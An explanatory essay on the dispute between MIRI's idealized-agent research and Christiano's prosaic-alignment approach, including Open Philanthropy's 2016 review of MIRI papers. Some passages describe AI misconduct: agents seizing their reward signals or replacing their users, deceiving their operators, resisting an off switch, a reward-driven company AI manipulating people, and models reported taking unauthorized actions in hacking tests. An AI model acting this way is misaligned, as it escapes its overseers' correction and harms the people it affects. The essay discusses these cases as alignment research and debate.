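# The prosaic-alignment critique of MIRI's idealized-agent research

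## What did MIRI study, and why did it start from unlimited computing power?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. For most of its early history it did strategy research, community building and rationality training. At the start of 2013 it turned to technical work, which for several years was mostly mathematics about idealized agents. These are models of perfect or near-perfect reasoners and decision-makers, often with unlimited computing power. Some AI researchers thought this was the wrong place to start. They expected advanced AI to come from ordinary machine learning. The researcher Paul Christiano later called this prospect "prosaic AGI", meaning AI of at least human level that uses known methods and no new idea about how intelligence works. These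 critics doubted that a theory of perfect reasoners would help make such AI safe.

MIRI and its prosaic-alignment critics are both working on alignment. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014), calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein also want to know why anyone should be confident that a system will do this, and they don't think testing can supply the reason. Their example is an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects designs, was meant to produce an oscillating circuit. It instead produced a radio that used the tracks on the circuit board to pick up a signal from a nearby computer, then amplified it. Tests on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant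 would not have revealed this, and a system smarter than its testers would have many more unexpected solutions available to it.

A neural network is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers. A training procedure repeatedly nudges the numbers until the outputs score well. No person writes down the resulting rules, so nobody can point to the rule behind each decision, as a programmer can with autopilot software. MIRI and its critics disagreed about more than whether machine learning would work. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of MIRI's October 2013 meeting with a funder. In it, MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, guessed that the fastest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but he thought a safe system would need a very different architecture, designed for safety from the beginning.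 Jacob Steinhardt, who was on the funder's side, was less sure. He saw a sliding scale: the more technical safety work people do, the later in development they can add safety.

### Chess on an impossible computer

MIRI's method, called unbounded analysis, is to solve a problem first for a computer with unlimited power and only later for real ones. The standard illustration is chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears could carry out the steps of Charles Babbage's calculating machine because each step followed necessarily from the last. In chess, neither a player's move nor the opponent's reply follows necessarily from the position, so Poe concluded that a mind must be at work. *Unbounded analysis*, an undated essay defending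 the method, credits Poe with spotting what makes chess hard, the explosion of possible moves, but calls his argument "still entirely wrong".

In 1950, Claude Shannon showed how a computer with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess. It would list every legal move, every legal reply, and so on until each line ended in a win, a loss or a draw. The list is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The computer would then work backwards from the ends. It would mark each position where it is to move with the best result it can reach, and each position where its opponent is to move with the worst result the opponent can force on it. Once it had marked the opening position, it could play perfectly.

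No computer could search the whole tree. In the same paper, Shannon turned to methods that need less computation, such as searching to a limited depth and judging the position there by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. That required further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the choice of move.

MIRI infers from this history that a problem nobody can solve with infinite computing power is one nobody can solve with less. This is almost trivially true, since any program that runs on a laptop would also run on a machine with infinite computing power. The argument relies more on a further claim, that people who can't specify a program for a task even with unlimited computing power are confused about the task, and should clear up that confusion before they write practical code. This claim about how discovery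 happens has exceptions, and Soares and Fallenstein grant that application has often come before theory. They argue that some of the theory should come first when mistakes can kill people.

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares turned the inference into a rule for choosing problems. "What would we still be unable to solve," he asked, "even if the challenge were far simpler?" Among the answers, MIRI chose problems that mathematicians could make progress on now, that ordinary AI research would probably neglect, and that people could not safely hand over to a machine.

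Soares's own example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of filling the universe with diamond, meaning carbon atoms that each bond to four others. Nobody knew how to write that program. Answering questions about pictures sounds harder, but brute force would be enough if an indestructible box showed the pictures, asked the questions and scored the answers. The computer could treat every program up to some length as a guess about how the box works, discard those that predict wrongly, and give the answers that the remaining programs predict will score best. Soares saw deep learning as a tool for doing, with a practical amount of computing power, what people could already do by brute force. He thought that making brute-force solutions practical mattered a great deal for building capable AI, and less for aligning it.

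The box must be indestructible because otherwise the plan with the highest score would very likely be to break it open and change the score.

### AIXI and its faults

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff gave the brute-force recipe an exact form, an ideal method for predicting a stream of data that is now known as Solomonoff induction. Every computer program counts as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program *n* bits long starts with weight 2^(−*n*), so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The method discards each program that the data contradict, then predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

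Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards in 2000 and called the resulting agent AIXI. Each program *p* now stands for a possible environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward. A policy π is a rule that picks an action after any history. AIXI scores each policy as

V(π) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*) × R(*p*, π)

where the sum runs over all programs that fit the history so far, and R(*p*, π) is the total reward that *p* would pay, up to some horizon, to an agent following π. AIXI acts on the policy with the highest score. No computer of any size can run it, because the sum covers infinitely many programs and no general test can tell which of them will ever give an output.

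MIRI's researchers admired AIXI, largely because it was defined precisely enough for them to identify exactly where it was wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls it "dualistic" because the agent stands outside its world, as a player sits outside a video game, and interacts with it only through fixed channels. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments contains it. It therefore can't properly represent the possibility that an anvil could fall on its hardware and end its plans. A real machine is a small part of the world it reasons about, so it can't hold a full model of that world.

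The reward is another weak point. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) describes a result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their own inputs, like rats pressing a lever wired to the reward circuits of their brains. Daniel Dewey found that if such an agent's rewards came from human users, it would try to replace the users with something that delivered rewards more reliably. The agent can be given a goal other than reward, and researchers are still developing this approach. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions. But a goal such as making diamond is hard to specify, because each of the agent's hypotheses is just a program that outputs predictions, and nothing inside it is labeled "carbon".

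### The four topics of highly reliable agent design

MIRI called its research programme agent foundations. The main part was highly reliable agent design (HRAD), in which MIRI looked for principled descriptions of how an AI should reason and make decisions. Soares and Fallenstein divided HRAD into four topics.

Work on realistic world-models starts from AIXI's faults. One problem is how to determine which possible worlds contain an agent that is part of its own environment, and what should count as a simple world. Another is how to identify diamond in a model of the world whose basic parts may change, for example from atoms to quantum fields.

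Decision theory is about what makes an action the best one. The obvious way to find the best action is to work out what would happen after each available action and compare the results. For a deterministic program, which will in fact take only one action, this requires defining what "would" happen if it took one of the others. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defecting, since defection gives the program a better result against either move. But the two must make the same move, and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. Soares and Fallenstein then ask what the program should do against an opponent that matches it only 98% of the time.

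Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerns an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself. The agent can't check everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It could instead try to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But an agent that relies on formal proof can't complete this argument, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency.

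That leaves logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but would take too much computation to work out. For example, a reasoner who has not computed the millionth digit of pi may be uncertain whether it is 5.

The definition of pi fixes all its digits, so the sentence is already either true or false as a matter of arithmetic. If it is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, in the logician's sense that the first can't hold without the second. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Our reasoner gives "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 1, so it must give the sentence about pi a probability of 1 too. If the sentence is false, the same steps give its negation a probability of 1, so the sentence gets 0. Either way, the reasoner can't give the sentence a probability between 0 and 1. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues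 (2017) make this argument with the 87,653rd digit in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

But the sensible answer is about 1/10, because there are ten possible digits, the known ones turn up about equally often, and the reasoner has no information that favours 5. Ordinary probability theory, however, assumes a reasoner who already sees every consequence of what they know. Simply dropping the rule about implication would remove too much logic, since the probabilities of the ten possible digits should still add up to 1. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) sets out the goal of respecting logical relations that the reasoner hasn't yet proved while also making good use of frequencies among similar claims. Later that year, *Logical Induction* (2016) presented an algorithm that does both in the long run.

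Pi is a simple example of this uncertainty. A program faces the same kind when it must choose between two ways of sorting a list without running both to see which is faster.

### From the whiteboard to machine learning

In an email that Soares (2016) reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described how this research was supposed to be applied to real systems, using an AI's off switch as his example. At first, people only joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Progress begins when they recognize the open problem of how to give an AI preferences under which it neither resists the switch nor tries to get someone to press it, which MIRI called utility indifference. They then find a solution assuming unlimited computing power, and "much later" they develop a version that works with whatever machine learning methods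 people are using by then.

Yudkowsky thought the techniques that end up in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, three paragraphs long, of the kind that makes a reviewer think "I could have thought of that". He did not expect the hard mathematics to remain in them. He counted Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference as a lot of progress, although it completely failed, because people who knew of it could see what needed fixing. On this view, a paper can be useful even if its proposal fails, but the research as a whole needs a lot of time. It reaches machine learning only in its last stage, where Yudkowsky himself estimated that gains in safety "may be a long time coming". The plan works only if those gains come before the dangerous systems do.

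An early objection to starting from unlimited computing power was that infinite computing differs in kind from even very large finite computing, and the whole difficulty may lie in that difference. AIXI seems to prove the point. In theory it solves a large part of general intelligence, but the approximation that Muehlhauser and Hibbard could cite in 2014 played Pac-Man and other simple games.

In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell suggested that lots of computing power might make a problem harder. Soares replied, correctly, that one can always leave the extra power unused. Another commenter worried that assuming unlimited computing power leads researchers to look in the wrong place, and asked what happens to the diamond goal if the one true model of the world turns out to have no carbon atoms in it. This commenter argued that only a reasoner like AIXI has enough computing power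 to rely on one true model. A limited system keeps several models, coarse and fine, and switches between them as needed, so it has to keep "carbon" meaning the same thing in each. The commenter expected experimental machine learning to solve that problem, since any general AI would need the answer.

MIRI's fuller reply was that it studied AIXI to find the concepts and nobody meant to run it, just as Deep Blue never searched the whole of Shannon's chess tree. Muehlhauser and Hibbard add that even if approximating AIXI leads nowhere, its exactness lets people prove what a broad class of agents would do, and that the results about agents seizing their rewards don't depend on infinite computation. This is a good defence of using AIXI to find dangers, but a weaker defence of using it to find solutions, because a solution has to fit the machine that people build.

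*Unbounded analysis* concedes part of this. Nobody can run the code, so some mistakes go uncaught, and researchers can easily simplify away what was confusing, for instance by letting an agent simulate its smarter successor exactly. One warning sign is a paper that was too easy to write. But the essay argues that critics who suspect a problem exists only in the idealized setting should show how a more realistic reasoner escapes it.

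Soares also cited a precedent. In the 1970s, people building expert systems out of piles of hand-made rules could have said that their field was too messy for exact theory. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out probabilistic graphical models, which made a whole class of makeshift solutions obsolete. Cannell answered that those models had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now displacing them almost everywhere. Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how their AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected to hear an explanation of the algorithm, and wondered whether Cannell expected to hear that it was "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The builders of the most capable systems of 2026 would have to give something close to the neural-net answer.

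## Why did Paul Christiano put the alignment of existing methods first, and what did MIRI answer?

In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment research should concentrate on prosaic AGI. He was finishing a doctorate in learning theory and had just reviewed MIRI's papers as a technical adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy. He pointed out that researchers could already write code that might reach superhuman performance, given enough computing power and some adjustment of its settings. Proposals for alignment existed, but none was developed enough for a programmer to know what to write, or even which experiments to run.

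Christiano didn't expect this gap to close by itself as AI improved. Building prosaic AGI would show people which approach works, fill in many details of design and training, and give them experimental data, but he didn't think a lack of that kind of information was holding back the alignment proposals of the time. Having the AI available might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

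Christiano expected superhuman prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn more reward. His example was an automated company rewarded for profit. It might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also influence government policy, or extort and manipulate people. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal, and the law could restrain it while it was weak, but neither the shareholders' control nor the company's weakness would last forever. Developers could agree to keep such systems under tight control, but anyone who didn't fully comply would gain an economic advantage. Christiano thought people would probably cope, but he was still "extremely unhappy" with the size of the risk.

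### What is it worth to know the design in advance?

In 2016 nobody knew what the eventual AI would look like, but Christiano put a limit on how much alignment researchers could gain by waiting to find out. In the worst case, every possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment. If the most likely design has probability *p*, a researcher who works on it today has a chance *p* of having worked on the right one. Knowing the design in advance would raise that chance to 1, so it would multiply the expected value of an hour's work by at most 1/*p*. If *p* is 1/4, for example, it would speed up the work at most fourfold.

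A commenter thought the formula should use the probability of the least likely design. If a team divides its effort among the designs in proportion to their probabilities, and the true design had a probability of 1/20, then only a twentieth of the effort went into it, and knowing the design in advance would have made the work twenty times faster. Christiano replied that he was counting the expected impact of the first unit of effort, which a researcher would spend on the most likely design. He agreed that an unlucky researcher might achieve far less than one who had known the design. So the bound is an average, and in the worst case, with *p* at 1/4, the researcher still has a three-in-four chance of having prepared for the wrong design. Even so, a factor of four is a much smaller penalty than people have in mind when they call early work pointless.

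Christiano also doubted that the worst case was realistic. The proposals he knew of barely depended on the details that builders would fill in later, such as tricks for making training more stable. He thought large choices about a system's architecture were most likely to matter, and there are fewer of those to guess among.

### Ten per cent, and ten times the value

Christiano gave prosaic AGI a "reasonable chance", which he put at more than 10%, and saw no convincing argument against it. Over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required their designers to understand thinking. He thought that someone forced in 1990 to describe a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given 10–20% to the same group of possibilities. If AGI did need a new idea, the resulting system would probably still use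 many of the same techniques, and would bring many of the same problems.

Christiano's more important reason for this priority was timing. He wrote that if prosaic AGI is possible, there is a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years (2026 to 2036). He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the earliest hours of work matter most. Suppose the chance of AI within 15 years is only 10%. The early case then contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the value of an hour's work, and all the later cases together contribute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. So even someone who thinks early AI is unlikely should plan mainly for it. Early AI is also more likely to be prosaic, because there is less time for new ideas.

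The factor of ten came from a rule of thumb about diminishing returns, and the result is sensitive to it. With a factor of three, the early case would have only a quarter of the value.

### What if nobody can align it?

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that "problem X can't be solved" is a very hard claim to get right, because it has to rule out every way anyone might solve X. He compared it to the claim that nobody can break into a particular computer system, and he thought no argument for infeasibility came near the rigour required. If the claim were true, people would badly need to know, since they could not catch up on alignment after building the AI and would have to coordinate to avoid catastrophe. He thought AI researchers probably wouldn't change course or talk seriously about coordination without strong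 evidence of infeasibility.

Christiano was right that it is hard to prove existing methods can't be aligned, but MIRI didn't need to show that. For someone choosing what to work on, it is enough that people probably won't solve the problem in time, and the difficulty of proving impossibility is no evidence that they will. Christiano's reply also suggests that the work will be useful either way, by producing a solution or an understanding of why there is none, but research can easily produce neither.

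Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, pressed this point. Dai argued that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible programs, so there is no fundamental obstruction to discover. They would just take more time and money to build than unaligned ones, for many "messy" reasons. Christiano answered that he was looking at one research programme at a time. He wanted a recipe that takes the programme's products (its hardware, its type of model, its training algorithm) and makes a competitive AI that isn't working towards anything bad, at an extra cost that grows more slowly than the cost of the programme itself. He expected that some programmes would have no such recipe, and thought that showing this would persuade people to handle them with care.

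Talk of coordination began without any such demonstration. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI credits the shift in opinion that year partly to the release of ChatGPT, whose capabilities made people worry.

Christiano wanted prosaic AGI to be the largest focus of alignment research, but he did not call the study of idealized agents worthless. He had written a paper with MIRI's Benya Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor in 2015. Open Philanthropy recorded that he had thought about these topics longer than its other technical advisers and "tended to be the most optimistic" about MIRI's work, although the advisers as a group doubted that it would help if deep learning led to powerful AI soon.

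### MIRI's reply: change which AI comes first

One of those advisers thought people were unlikely to develop a strongly principled understanding of how practical AI systems reason. Soares, replying in September 2016, agreed that this was the default outcome. He guessed that two other disagreements explained most of the difference in priorities. He thought aligning a smarter-than-human system without such an understanding would be harder than the advisers believed. He also thought it was easier than they believed to use basic research to change which kind of advanced AI comes first.

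MIRI's strategy depended on two claims, that ordinary machine learning can't be aligned and that basic research can divert the field to better systems. If ordinary machine learning can be aligned, nobody has to replace it. If it can't, but basic research fails to divert the field, there will be no systems to which a theory of better ones applies.

In a fundraising post that autumn, MIRI wrote that the designs people could align were a small target in a very wide space of possible AIs. It hoped to seed the field with ideas so that the developers of the first general reasoning machines would choose from designs more understandable than those of 2016. MIRI had seven technical researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million, and its plan depended on much larger organizations taking up its ideas.

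Taylor, who knew both sides well, described the dispute as one about "messy" and "principled" AI. Messy AI is whatever a search procedure such as gradient descent happens to find, while principled AI follows from a theory of reasoning. By Taylor's account, the two camps agreed that a very intelligent system could have silly goals, that it would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patching individual failures would not fix the cause. They disagreed about how to handle a confusing problem. If a neural network learns to predict mathematics, MIRI's researchers would say that the puzzle of logical uncertainty remains hidden inside the network. Christiano started from the premise that safety researchers are a small part of the field and so are unlikely to invent the most capable methods. He concluded that they should learn to turn whatever methods work best into aligned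 systems that are nearly as capable.

Taylor leaned towards Christiano's approach but thought MIRI's was useful too. People can train a system on any task whose results they can score easily. For other tasks, the system has to learn rules of reasoning that carry over from the tasks it was trained on, and Taylor reported that both camps considered this a good problem for idealized methods. A theorist might first solve it with an algorithm too slow to run, and Christiano's techniques might then distil the solution into a neural network.

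### Squiggles

Christiano hoped to train a modest AI that accepts correction, use it to help train a stronger one, and repeat the process. In 2018 Yudkowsky objected that this plan repeatedly assumed that training for X produces X. He expected X plus "weird squiggles", places where the learned behaviour departs from the intended behaviour on inputs that look ordinary. Image classifiers already had squiggles, since a change too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. Yudkowsky did not think any feasible amount of computing power would remove them. He argued that a powerful system would also encounter them more often, because its search for unusual plans would lead it into unusual situations. If the first AI in the chain had squiggles, it could not be trusted to train the next.

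Yudkowsky and Soares both cited evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who want other things, and some of them use birth control.

Yudkowsky thought deference to human correction would be especially hard to train. He imagined a superintelligence that is otherwise brilliant but believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17), keeps believing it even when this harms its own interests, and never lets the mistake spread to the rest of its arithmetic. Such a mind may be possible, but training on examples of how people think it would behave would probably not produce one, because nearly everything else it learned would conflict with the belief. He expected that as a system grew more intelligent, what it learned would conflict with deference in the same way.

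Christiano replied that he didn't really know what a squiggle was, beyond the familiar fact that models do badly on data unlike their training data. The remedy is to keep training on the strange inputs that the system itself produces, as those inputs change. He guessed that a larger model with more data would also resist the doctored pictures, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. He accepted that retraining fails if a single error disables the means of retraining. He hoped for a model that never makes that kind of error, and it could be very cautious, leaving a wide margin around anything irreversible. That is a much easier target than an exact copy of human wishes, but it still requires a way to tell, before any disaster, whether a model actually keeps the margin or only appears to.

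Christiano and MIRI did not settle whether aligning existing methods should come first. The summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as messy and not yet precise.

### How MIRI's bet turned out

MIRI's most direct attempt to change which AI comes first was a programme it began in 2017. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI was seeking "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small adjustments. Its researchers also wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language. The aim was what MIRI calls deconfusion, or becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares's example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but is now something a student can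 handle.

The programme was hard to reconcile with the 2016 strategy. Soares wrote that the new foundations did not have to match machine learning in efficiency or speed of development, which left it unclear why a company in a hurry would adopt them. MIRI also kept most of the work private by default, so other researchers could hardly build on the results.

By the end of 2020 Soares judged that the private research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he said he didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left. MIRI spent more than $7 million that year. His judgment didn't cover all of agent foundations, and MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals. Even so,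 MIRI was by then paying for some work on the rival approach, and the same review listed a survey by MIRI's Evan Hubinger of 11 proposals for prosaic alignment.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, with the goal of an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI said this was partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The two models made it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with "relatively few (or no) additional algorithmic advances". That comes close to granting Christiano's premise, but MIRI concluded that if prosaic AGI was near and nobody could align it in time, it should be stopped. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

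The agent-foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI reported in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had lost hope that it would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the researchers as a separate group under its legal umbrella but decided against it. Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and had by then been out of work for over a month. The same newsletter also announced that Christiano had become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

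By December 2025, MIRI had a communications team, a governance team and "a small amount" of in-house alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller, that year. MIRI was $6 million short of its target for reserves and unsure how many people it could hire. Two gifts in early 2026, of $10 million and $2.9 million, helped to roughly triple its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). In autumn 2026, MIRI published AI news and analysis, and a memo on China's willingness to negotiate over AI.

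### How Christiano's bet turned out

Deep learning became the route to the most capable systems without the deeper theory of intelligence that MIRI wanted first. The training differs from what Christiano pictured in 2016. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text on an enormous body of human writing, and then use reinforcement learning. This made one of his problems easier. In 2016 he wrote that nobody could use reinforcement learning to carry out human wishes, rather than to maximize an easily calculated reward. After the first stage of training, a language model already has a great deal of information about what people mean when they ask for something. Developers can then train it on people's judgments of its answers, a method that Christiano helped to develop. He later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

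So researchers who expected prosaic AI had methods to test and improve, which was much of what Christiano had promised them. It is less clear how well those methods hold up under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported in September that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions during tests of their hacking abilities, and that these actions caused or could have caused real-world harm. These incidents alone don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use, or whether better training would have prevented them.

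Christiano had also worried that developers would gain by skimping on caution. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, according to Fortune. Both were also reportedly working on more powerful models, and OpenAI had begun training one on August 28.

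## What did Open Philanthropy's reviewers find in MIRI's papers, and what did MIRI answer?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, and it found the research unusually hard to judge because so few outsiders had the right background. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent papers or results and set up a review with four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight commissioned external reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's work would make AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

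Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra researcher would add, so it asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff when choosing the five items, rather than simply pick its most impressive mathematics. Favouring newer staff also helped to keep out older work that Christiano might have helped to write. All five items belonged to HRAD. One was about systems that reason about themselves, and four were about logical uncertainty.

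### "Technically nontrivial, but unimpressive"

That was the overall opinion of both groups of reviewers. After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the five items to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. Some of them thought a version of MIRI's programme could be valuable if pursued well, and Open Philanthropy called its own low opinion of the programme's relevance "particularly tentative".

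The exception was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. HOL is a formal logic in which software can check proofs. Gödel's theorem limits how far a program can trust its successors, and Fallenstein and Kumar got round this limit by assuming that certain enormous infinite sets exist. Each extra assumption adds one more layer of trust, so with ten of them, a program could approve a successor that could approve its own successor, and so on for ten generations.

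Open Philanthropy published most of the reviews of three papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The external reviewer of the HOL paper guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, but noted that nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research".

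Two of the papers on logical uncertainty did worse. *Inductive Coherence* describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences while respecting the logical relations between them. An external reviewer noted that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially, roughly as 2^(2^*n*), which passes four billion when *n* is 5. The reviewer also suspected that someone who stopped the algorithm early couldn't tell how close its answer was to the final one.

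*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* treats long computations as questions whose answers arrive later and later. Its algorithm learns to predict as well as the best of a set of forecasters, provided that one of them already makes the best possible predictions from the available data. One external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct proof.

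Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000. It didn't fully trust its own assessment, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. It wanted some researchers to study how standard approaches could go wrong. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

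### Heuristics, limits and Lemma 7

Soares answered the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). An adviser had doubted that the problem in the HOL paper would ever arise, arguing that real AI systems will mostly use heuristics, or rules of thumb, and will prove things only when that is useful. Soares replied that a heuristic approximates something, and if the thing it approximates wouldn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. He added that self-reference can cause trouble even without formal logic. If one program does the opposite of whatever a second program predicts it will do, the prediction will be wrong no matter how the second program makes it.

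But Soares also agreed with another adviser that reasoners who use probabilities probably wouldn't face the same obstacle as those who rely on proof. After all, people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He wanted to turn this intuition into mathematics. That is a reasonable aim for basic research, but in stating it he conceded much of the adviser's point, since people already trust themselves without the theory.

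The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* objected that the paper is about what a reasoner will eventually conclude. A system could meet the paper's standard and still be certain today of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computation would correct the error. This adviser wanted to know whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably", and gave double Q-learning as an example of better research.

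Q-learning trains a system to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. The system values a situation at the highest of its estimates for the actions available there. The estimates contain random errors, and the highest is often one that is too high by chance, so the system tends to overvalue situations. If ten actions are all worth nothing, the highest of ten noisy estimates will still usually be above zero. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, based on different experience, and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it. An action overestimated in one set is usually not overestimated as much in the other. The adviser noted that this correction had also improved deep reinforcement learning.

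Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort, but thought machine-learning researchers would make progress on such problems without MIRI, which explains why MIRI left double Q-learning to others. He also defended the slow algorithm, because earlier ideal methods, such as Solomonoff induction, can't run on any computer. To him, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", "which is progress". Neither point explains how a guarantee about the distant future helps anyone judge a system that has to act now.

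An external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found gaps in the proof of Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends. One step takes a bound that holds for any number fixed in advance and applies it to a random quantity. This is invalid. For example, a gambler might have at most a 5% chance of winning $100 or more, but the chance of winning at least as much as the gambler in fact wins is still 100%. The proof also assumes without proof that a certain sequence is a Markov chain, in which each step depends on the past only through the present.

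Soares admitted in his reply that the proof was "a bit lax", but he didn't mention the misused bound, for which the reviewer had already suggested a repair. His MIRI colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications, which confirmed that the sequence is a Markov chain, and MIRI updated the paper. The reviewer suspected that the whole proof could be fixed with considerable effort, so the gaps are stronger evidence of a lack of care than of a poor choice of subject.

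### What could an unfavourable review show?

Before the reviews came in, Soares told Open Philanthropy how likely he thought external reviewers were to call each paper "good", "meh" or "bad".

| Paper | Soares's chance of "good" | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Neither external reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | Both external reviewers saw little significance and doubted the rigour |
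| *Optimal Predictors* (a draft by Vadim Kosoy) | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | Important and hard to do, but not yet tried in practice |

If these forecasts were right, the external reviews were at most weak evidence against the papers. Suppose *Asymptotic Convergence* was real progress, but external reviewers had only an 8% chance of calling it good. The chance of a worse verdict was then 92%, compared with at most 100% if the paper was worthless. A worse verdict could therefore multiply the odds that the paper was worthless rather than real progress by at most 1/0.92, or about 1.09. For *Inductive Coherence*, the same calculation gives 1.25.

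The forecasts were only partly right. Soares correctly expected complaints that MIRI had ignored standard simplifications. He gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance, but it got the warmest review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect, and the reviewer who found the gaps wrote that its validity could not be established.

Accepting the forecasts also weakens MIRI's case for funding, because a funder has little reason to pay for work if qualified outsiders can't tell its successes from its failures. Open Philanthropy acknowledged MIRI's warning but saw no compelling alternative to asking experts. One critic argued that if MIRI couldn't convince Dewey, who had worked with it before and had given it 100 hours, it was unlikely to convince the wider field. Soares blamed much of that failure on his own explanations. Midway through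 the review, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and Soares found many misunderstandings in it.

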